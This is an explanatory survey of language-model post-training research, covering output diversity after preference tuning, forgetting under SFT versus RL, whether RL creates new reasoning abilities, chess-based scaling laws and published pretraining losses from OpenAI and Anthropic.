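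SFT need not reduce variety, since imitation should reproduce whatever variety the examples have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be either less or more varied than their target, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases. Part of the loss of variety may come from the format of conversations. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues report that the special tokens marking speakers' turns make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even when the program samples unlikely tokens more often than usual.

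Preference training has a further problem, apart from the objective's own tendency to concentrate on high-scoring answers. People like familiar text. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct and checked which answer the raters found more helpful. They tended to favour the one that a base model considered more likely. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

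r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π₀(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π₀ is the starting model and α measures the liking for typical text. Using two different base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07. If we put this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, we get

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Equally good answers would keep their original proportions if α were zero, but a positive α makes the more typical ones more likely. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, although the first joke is no better than the others. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct this bias, as with any preference that most raters share.

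In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model was asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", and each time it wrote about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold.

### When variety matters, and how to restore it

Users often want low variety. Someone who asks for a drug's maximum dose needs the right figure every time, and a company doesn't want its chatbot to describe two different refund policies. Low variety is a problem when many answers are equally good and someone needs several of them, for instance to choose a story idea, simulate a range of people or search for prompts that break another model. Developers rarely notice the loss of variety if their raters see only one answer at a time.

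Variety also matters when a model's output becomes training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 maths problems and trained smaller models on them. When the problems were requested in the ordinary way, the smaller models averaged 30.6% on three maths benchmarks, lower than the 32.8% they scored without this training. With more varied problems, their average rose to as much as 37.5%.

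Zhang and colleagues got these problems with a prompt that asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. The variety of Tülu 3's poems was 10.8% after DPO, and the same method raised it to about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. So post-training had made the varied answers less likely without removing them. For "Without a goodbye", the new prompt led to stories about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed at work.

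Asking for probabilities may not be the important part of this method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers to a question, and the method did about the same or worse overall. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, for example, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, while the request with probabilities covered 87.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, people rated sets of jokes almost as varied when the prompt asked for five jokes without probabilities, though asking for probabilities helped more with stories and poems.

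Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as training on a range of valid answers, favouring good but rare answers when selecting preference data, and adding a reward for novelty.

### Why RL forgets less

Training on one task can also make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained with either SFT or GRPO, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on the unrelated benchmarks. This avoids the mismatch in learning rates that weakened the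 RLSR comparison.

When RL and SFT did equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all their earlier ability, while the SFT models had lost much of theirs, especially after maths training. Using larger models (7 and 14 billion parameters) didn't reduce the forgetting from SFT. The answers used for SFT came from other models (DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry), so SFT trained the small model to write text quite unlike its own.

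Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used a small network and simple tasks. The network first learned to recognise pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. It labelled a digit by naming any digit of the same parity, so "0", "2" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

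Forgetting depended on how much training had changed the network's outputs for the digits, as measured by KL divergence. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained only 34–58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples are as close to that model as possible. For the digits, the researchers could construct this ideal dataset exactly, by taking the starting network's probabilities for each picture, removing the wrong labels and rescaling the rest. Suppose the network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even labels 18% and each odd label 2%. The ideal dataset then uses each even label 20% of the time. One of the ordinary SFT datasets labelled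 every even digit "0". Both datasets contain only correct labels, but for this picture the KL divergence from the starting network, averaged over the new labels, is 0.11 for the ideal dataset and 1.71 for the other.

SFT on the ideal dataset caused even less forgetting than RL. So in this experiment, SFT's forgetting came from the choice of examples, not from maximum likelihood itself. For language tasks, nobody can list all the correct answers and their probabilities, so the practical substitute is to sample from the model and keep the correct answers. RL with a pass/fail reward does something similar at every step. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that such training ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting model, under conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

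Two differences between RL and SFT might explain the result. RL trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data), and it also uses wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. Training on only the model's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. Training on a fixed set of right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This suggests that on-policy data is the main reason.

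They don't know why distance on one task predicts losses on others, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. The pattern might also be weaker for learned rewards, since a stronger KL penalty didn't fully restore the abilities InstructGPT lost during RLHF.

### Combining models trained on different tasks

Conflicts between tasks also appear when developers train a separate model for each task and then merge the models' parameters. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and five tasks that a program can check. They trained one set of models with SFT and another with GRPO, then merged the models in pairs. With a merging method that discards small and conflicting changes to the parameters, the average scores before and after merging were:

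| Task | SFT | SFT, merged | RL | RL, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |

The RL models lost less performance on every task except ranking. The puzzles give the clearest comparison because both models started at about the same level. When the researchers moved the parameters by the same distance in a random direction, neither kind of model got much worse, so the losses came from changes that conflicted with the other task. Results were similar with two other RL algorithms and with base models of 3 and 24 billion parameters.

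According to Ren and colleagues, one reason is that RL changes the model very little once it succeeds reliably. With a pass/fail reward and a success rate of p, the average size of the advantage (the reward minus its average) is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.02 when it succeeds 99% of the time. SFT keeps training the model to match the exact wording of its examples even after it has learned to answer correctly.

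They also credit both on-policy data and learning from wrong answers, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found that learning from them made little difference. In Ren and colleagues' maths runs, the total change to the parameters was 6.5 for SFT, 2.4 for SFT on the model's own correct answers and 0.8 for RL. On-policy data accounts for most of that reduction, and learning from wrong answers may account for some of the rest. But the size of the parameter change predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, so these figures don't settle the disagreement.

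## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Models forget less under RL than under SFT because RL trains them on answers they already give. For the same reason, RL might be unable to teach a model to do anything it couldn't already do. In ordinary maths and coding, RL with checkable rewards mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. In controlled experiments, RL has also taught models to solve longer problems by combining steps they already knew, but there is little evidence that it produces entirely new strategies.

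### One attempt or many

The debate turns on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model can solve 90% of the problems in a test, each in one attempt out of ten. A tuned version solves 60% of the problems on every attempt, all of which the base model can also solve, and never solves the rest.

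| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 60% |
| 10 | 59% | 60% |
| 20 | 79% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% |

The tuned model is better for someone who needs a single answer, but 100 attempts from the base model are better for someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running tests on code. Tuning raised pass@1 by 51 points here, but the tuned model can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

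In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k answers that include a correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 53%. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats pass@k as a measure of what RL can learn, because RL can only reinforce correct reasoning that turns up in the samples.

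### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and problems with images. The maths tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

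In one RL training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. On another maths benchmark, RL moved many problems from rarely solved to almost always solved, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. On competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all of those that its RL-trained version could.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning was new by measuring the perplexity of the RL-trained model's solutions under the base model. These solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more typical of its own. This check used only two problems, and the contrast with distillation is stronger evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored well above its base model at every k tested, which shows that the test can detect an expanded range of solvable problems.

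RL could still have improved the models a lot without creating new abilities. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Part of the fall in pass@k comes from the loss of variety. Sampling less probable tokens from the RL-trained model helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This resembles the puzzling RLHF result that a stronger penalty reduced variety. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. In its simplified model, training can settle on a wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. Most groups of attempts at such a problem contain no success. These groups don't reward the wrong answer, but updates from other problems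 can presumably make the correct approach even less likely.

Yue and colleagues tested open models from early 2025, whose RL runs were short by current standards. They leave open whether much more RL could give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

### Lucky guesses

A maths benchmark usually checks only the final answer, and a model can reach the right one by bad reasoning. Competition problems of the kind Yue and colleagues used have whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get 12% of these problems right at least once in 128 attempts, and 64% in 1,024 attempts.

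*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. In the table's example, the base model scores 90% and the RL-trained model 60% when τ is 5%, but when τ is 50%, the base model scores 0% and the RL-trained model still scores 60%. This measure excludes most lucky guesses, but it also excludes real solutions that a model finds only rarely, which are the ones in dispute.

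In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was correct too. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning and checked the model's reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024.

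They also show why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, attempts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of 1.46 and those with faulty reasoning get −0.36, so updates favour correct reasoning on average even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The model already reasoned correctly in some attempts, so the reasoning isn't new.

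Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 rarely solved grade-school problems that the base model got right, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. On the much harder competition problems, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 (leaving out an ambiguous case) and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are tiny, but they don't suggest that the base model was mostly guessing. The base model's advantage also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RL-trained model kept a lead on a recent coding benchmark, so the programming results conflict as well.

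Some of the disagreement comes from how ability is measured. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that the shape of the pass@k curve changes with the task, model size and sampling settings, and advises caution in treating the curve as the limit of a model's reasoning.

### Longer runs and combined skills

Another reply is that RL needs more time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) restarted a run that seemed to have reached a plateau and continued it for 2,000 steps. Accuracy, not counting formatting errors, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Early training had mostly taught the model to format its answers, and about 86% of the amplification of the model's internal features was complete after 50 steps. Reasoning improved more slowly. But the base model, given 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that RL had fixed,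 solved all of them, so the improvement doesn't show that longer training gave the model new abilities.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine several skills. A model may know how to double a number and how to add three, yet fail when it has to do one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can teach a model to compose skills it already has. The ability carried over to a different task where the model had never practised combining skills, provided it already knew that task's basic skills. Yuan and colleagues saw no such effect when they trained on the same data with next-token prediction. In a comment on the paper, they add that the pass@k gap between the models may shrink on easy problems but widens dramatically on hard ones.

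*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model that learned to rewrite strings of symbols. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers improved results early on, but the improvement then levelled off.

Models trained with RL on separate skills don't always learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but didn't improve accuracy on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a different strategy from the ones in training.

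Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that the conflicting studies used problems of different difficulty. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what it had seen. A program checked every step as well as the answer, which ruled out lucky guesses. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems by up to 42%. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

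This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no gain at large k, since pretraining covers standard maths and coding tasks well. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within several. They also recommend retesting problems as the model improves, because those that were too hard will gradually become solvable.

The model still had to learn the basics in pretraining. In another experiment, it saw one setting, such as a zoo, in problems of every length during pretraining, and a different setting, such as a school, only in the simplest problems. If these simple problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL on both settings failed to transfer the skill to the second setting. With 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

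### Choosing among known strategies

RL can also raise accuracy by teaching a model when to use each method it knows. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied this in *Select and Improve*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and arithmetic that wraps around at 11, so that 7 + 3 + 10 is 9. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols to make the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic less useful. In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result.

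The researchers used SFT to teach one model to work forwards through the operations, another to work backwards from the result, and a third to use either method at random. All three solved about 80% of problems with 2 to 5 operations. RL on problems with 6 to 9 operations then separated them:

| Methods in SFT | Accuracy on longer problems after RL |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 50% |
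| Both | at least 95% |

The third model had learned to work forwards when it had the starting number and backwards when it had the result. The other two each mastered the problems that suited its only method and hardly improved on the rest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw RL produce the missing method. RL also made the model more accurate within a method, but this contributed less, and only when RL used harder problems than SFT had.

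When a model learns to choose one method more often, it can look as if it has acquired a habit. When the researchers chose RL problems so that 90% suited working forwards, the model worked forwards about 90% of the time. They suggest that this may also explain why reasoning models start to check and correct themselves during RL. If checking helps on the training problems, RL will make it more common.

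The best-known case of this is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model trained alongside R1. DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT and a reward for the final answer. According to hungleai's *Improving LLM Reasoning with RL Post-Training*, over thousands of updates the model began to reason step by step, check its work and change strategy. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) got long reasoning and self-reflection from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model using only 8,000 maths examples. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, and for R1 DeepSeek added a small SFT stage before RL.

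R1-Zero showed that RL can make a model reason at length without prior SFT on worked examples, but this doesn't mean that RL created the reasoning. Yue and colleagues found long solutions with self-correction among the base models' own samples, and they cite several studies that trace this behaviour to pretraining. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* reports that, according to several sources, this kind of RL only became workable with base models from about 2024 onwards. If RL could create the behaviour from scratch, the quality of the base model should have mattered less.

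### Why prediction prepares a model for reward

RL depends on the base model giving good answers often enough to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why next-token prediction should produce such a model when nobody trains it for pass@k. They define a model's coverage profile as

Cov_N = P[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ]

where p is the distribution behind the training data, q is the model, and the probability is over answers y drawn from p. It is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too improbable, so a lower value is better. If an answer has a probability of 10% in the data and 0.05% in the model, the ratio is 200. That answer counts as missing for N = 100 but not for N = 1,000.

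Chen and colleagues prove that coverage determines how well a model does when it makes about N attempts and the one with the highest reward is selected. The data must contain good answers. The theory is less complete for RL itself, and they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Pretraining loss is a much cruder guide. The KL divergence from data to model is the average of log(p/q), while the coverage profile describes the tail, where the model is badly wrong. The general bound that connects them is

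Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

If a model's excess loss is only 0.01 per token, the KL divergence over a 1,000-token answer is 10. To guarantee from this bound that the model misses at most 10% of answers, the number of attempts N would have to be e^101, far more than anyone could make.

Coverage can be fine even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose one answer in 1,000 in the data is unusual and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the unusual answer never appears in the training set, in which case the best-fitting model may give it zero probability. That would make the KL divergence infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of answers.

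Maximum likelihood favours good coverage because the logarithm heavily penalizes omissions. Each training example that the model makes at least 1,000 times too improbable adds at least log 1,000, or about 6.9, to its loss compared with the true distribution. If 5% of 10,000 examples were like this, they would add at least 3,450 in total. The model could only make up for this by overrating other examples, and it can gain only so much that way because its probabilities must add up to 1. A model with many omissions is therefore unlikely to fit the data best. Chen and colleagues formalize this argument in a theorem showing that coverage improves with more data, without the direct dependence on answer length that weakens the KL bound.

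The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data exactly and that training finds the best fit. Actual training updates the parameters a little at a time. In a simplified model of this process, coverage can still worsen when answers are long, though rescaling the updates fixes this. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with paths through graphs, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The snapshot with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one to start RL from, and they propose choosing a snapshot by testing coverage instead.

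### Chess from pretraining to reward

Measuring how pretraining affects RL requires many runs of both, which would be too expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026). They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Each move is four tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 81.

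SFT then taught the models to reason in moves, with a training example for each chess puzzle that listed several ways the game might continue and ended with the best one. In RL, the model got a reward of 1 if it found every move in the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The test had 1,480 puzzles in five levels of difficulty. To prevent the models from remembering answers, the researchers removed from the pretraining data every game that passed through a position in the puzzles.

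They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Pass@1 kept rising with RL, but pass@16 rose only for the smallest model. For the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Additional pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same amount of RL did, which fits the results of Yue and colleagues.

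The success rate after RL on puzzles of intermediate difficulty followed a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on RL, in arithmetic operations. The function f gives the success rate when RL uses 10²⁰ operations, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The law approximates, with a straight line, the middle of the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL runs.

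The fitted formula for f is roughly

f(L) = 0.03 + 130 e^(−12.85 L)

so if the loss falls from 0.52 to 0.50, the predicted success rate rises from 19% to 24%. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by success after RL. The rank correlation had a size of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Pretraining loss predicted success after long RL better than it predicted success before RL.

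Models with more pretraining also improved faster with RL. In fits that each left out one model size, ten times as much pretraining text added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, and ten times as many parameters added between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

### How to divide the compute

To find the best split between pretraining and RL, Shen and colleagues combined the joint law with a formula for pretraining loss of the kind Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to text, then calculated the expected success rate for hundreds of ways of dividing each budget. The calculated best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20% where the best model size was 50 million parameters to about 28% where it was 680 million. In the actual runs with the smallest model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

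With a small compute budget, more pretraining is the better choice because RL gains little from a weak starting model. With a larger budget, further pretraining lowers the loss by less, and more of the compute is better used for RL. A range of splits near the best one gives almost the same result, but the whole range shifts towards RL as budgets grow. These splits are measured in arithmetic operations. Measured in hours or money, the RL share could be quite different, because generating attempts is slow.

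### Known moves, rare moves and wrong moves

Chess also lets researchers see how RL changes each decision, because they can calculate the probability of every legal move. If RL only sharpened the SFT model's preferences, it would raise all the probabilities to the same power and rescale them, as in the example of the coffee jokes, and the order of the moves would not change. Shen and colleagues found that after 750 steps of RL, the single power that fit best was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models' move probabilities.

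On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves already among the SFT model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. But it also more often raised the probability of the SFT model's most probable wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most probable, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

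The training method probably explains this, though the study didn't test it. On an easy puzzle, the model tries the correct move often, so most groups of attempts reinforce it. On a hard one, GRPO gives a rare success a large weight, but usually every attempt fails, and the model's behaviour then depends on habits it picks up elsewhere. Since 70% of the RL puzzles came from the two easiest levels, these habits probably favour the obvious move, which is often wrong on a hard puzzle. The model also gets no reward for a correct first move if it makes a mistake later.

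Pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat because the models become able to solve some puzzles and lose the ability to solve others. RL also widened the models' search more than it deepened it. They considered more and better candidate moves but still struggled with long sequences.

### From chess to mathematics, and to larger models

To check this outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL on maths problems. Lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher success rate after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. They used only one model size, so they couldn't test how the best split between pretraining and RL changes with scale.

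The joint law predicts well within the range of the experiments, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points when the researchers left out one run at a time. It was less accurate for a larger model. When they left out every run with the 680-million-parameter model, the error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes. Success also can't keep rising in a straight line, and on easy puzzles the stronger models were already levelling off.

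The numbers would probably differ for language, because chess needs no knowledge of the world, every puzzle has one correct solution, and a program can check answers perfectly. Shen and colleagues say their figures aren't predictions for language models. The 28% figure is therefore not a reliable target for a model a thousand times larger, but the maths check supports the finding that better pretraining makes RL more productive.

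### What counts as new

A language model gives almost every text some probability above zero, so a base model can in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even sampling tokens at random would produce a correct one. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets. RL routinely creates new abilities if the base model gets one attempt, but when it got about a thousand, RL rarely did so on the maths benchmarks of 2025, though it did on some synthetic tasks.

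In a stricter sense, a new ability would be a strategy that the base model never uses. There is little evidence that RL creates such strategies. RL didn't produce the missing method in *Select and Improve*, and the base model already played the rare chess moves occasionally. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in eight attempts 28% of the time. These experiments used small models and fairly short runs, so they don't rule out that much larger RL runs could find new strategies.

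But RL can make a practically impossible task feasible without teaching the model new strategies. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 21% of the time. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that chaining skills in this way is how RL goes beyond sharpening. Because the base model would almost never earn a reward on the full task, RL would have to start with tasks of a few steps and move to longer ones as the model improved.

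## How much of current capability comes from each stage

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models, so outsiders can compare how well a model predicts text with what it can do after post-training. OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, although the models became far more capable, so most of that progress probably came after pretraining. Since early 2026 the losses have been falling quickly again. Among open models, about half of the yearly improvement remains when comparing models with the same loss. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, supervised fine-tuning, distillation and longer reasoning all contribute to that half, but the published data don't show how much each contributes.

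### What the two companies measured

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and he published OpenAI's figures to start the discussion. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both companies measured base models, so the losses don't depend on RL.

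OpenAI's test text is a fixed set of code from its own codebase. A member of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, called this codebase very good held-out text because the company knows it isn't publicly available. A model can't score well on it by having memorised it from the web. The team joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

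Code is fairly predictable, so these losses are low. At a loss of 0.91, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric mean), and at 0.76 about 47%. This difference compounds with each token, so for a function of 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million times higher.

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that only the trends in Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are comparable, because each company tests on its own code. The loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't show that Claude is three times better at prediction. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also change the loss per token. Suppose two models give a file the same total probability, with a total loss of 240. If one tokeniser splits the file into 300 tokens and the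 other into 250, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.96, although the models predicted the file equally well.

Percentages are a slightly better comparison. The loss fell by 15% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, and by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. But part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody could predict every choice a programmer makes, and how large that part is for either company is unknown. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the irreducible part is 0.6, but about a quarter if it is 0.3.

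### Pachocki's case for prediction

Pachocki's evidence that later techniques mostly draw on what prediction has built is that new abilities have arrived as the loss fell. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the levels he gives:

| Loss | Model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
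| below 0.80 | recent models | large advances in computer security and maths |
| about 0.76 | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open maths problems |

When OpenAI switched to the last of these models, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further important abilities to emerge at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know which ones, and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

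*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even while they were improving on other tasks. The pattern also appeared with continuous measures of performance, so all-or-nothing grading can't fully explain it.

Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the fact, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The later models in the table also had much more RL, so they differ in more than their loss. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering the loss. He could reply that reasoning only became useful once GPT-4's pretraining was good enough, which fits the evidence that RL works badly on weak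 base models. That would make good pretraining a precondition, but it wouldn't show how much the later stages add.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan answers with models that have almost the same loss and very different abilities. As a measure of ability, Kaplan uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the original index, from the research group Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, apparently because these two models fix the scale. Anthropic's figures, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Kaplan's post, include:

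| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to RL. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 did but scored 12 points lower.

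GPT-4.5 still scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither model reasons at length before answering. If their post-training was similar, GPT-4.5's additional pretraining accounts for roughly 10 points, compared with 22 points for all the differences between o3 and GPT-4o.

Epoch's own results, which include margins of error, also support the OpenAI comparisons. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 between 131 and 139 and o3 between 144 and 149, and the ranges for GPT-4o and o1 don't overlap either. The ranges for Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet overlap slightly, so the evidence from Claude is weaker.

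Longer reasoning before answering accounts for an unknown part of these gains. Epoch tested o1 and o3 at their "high" settings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, whereas GPT-4o answers more or less directly. RL taught the reasoning models to use those tokens well, but generating them also takes extra compute on every question. A fairer test of RL would give GPT-4o and the reasoning models the same compute per question, for example by letting GPT-4o answer many times and taking its most common answer.

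Anthropic's newest models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Opus 5.5 had the worst loss of the three, 0.243, but scored 177.4, higher than the August model. Measurement error could explain some of these small gaps, and the August model may have had less post-training.

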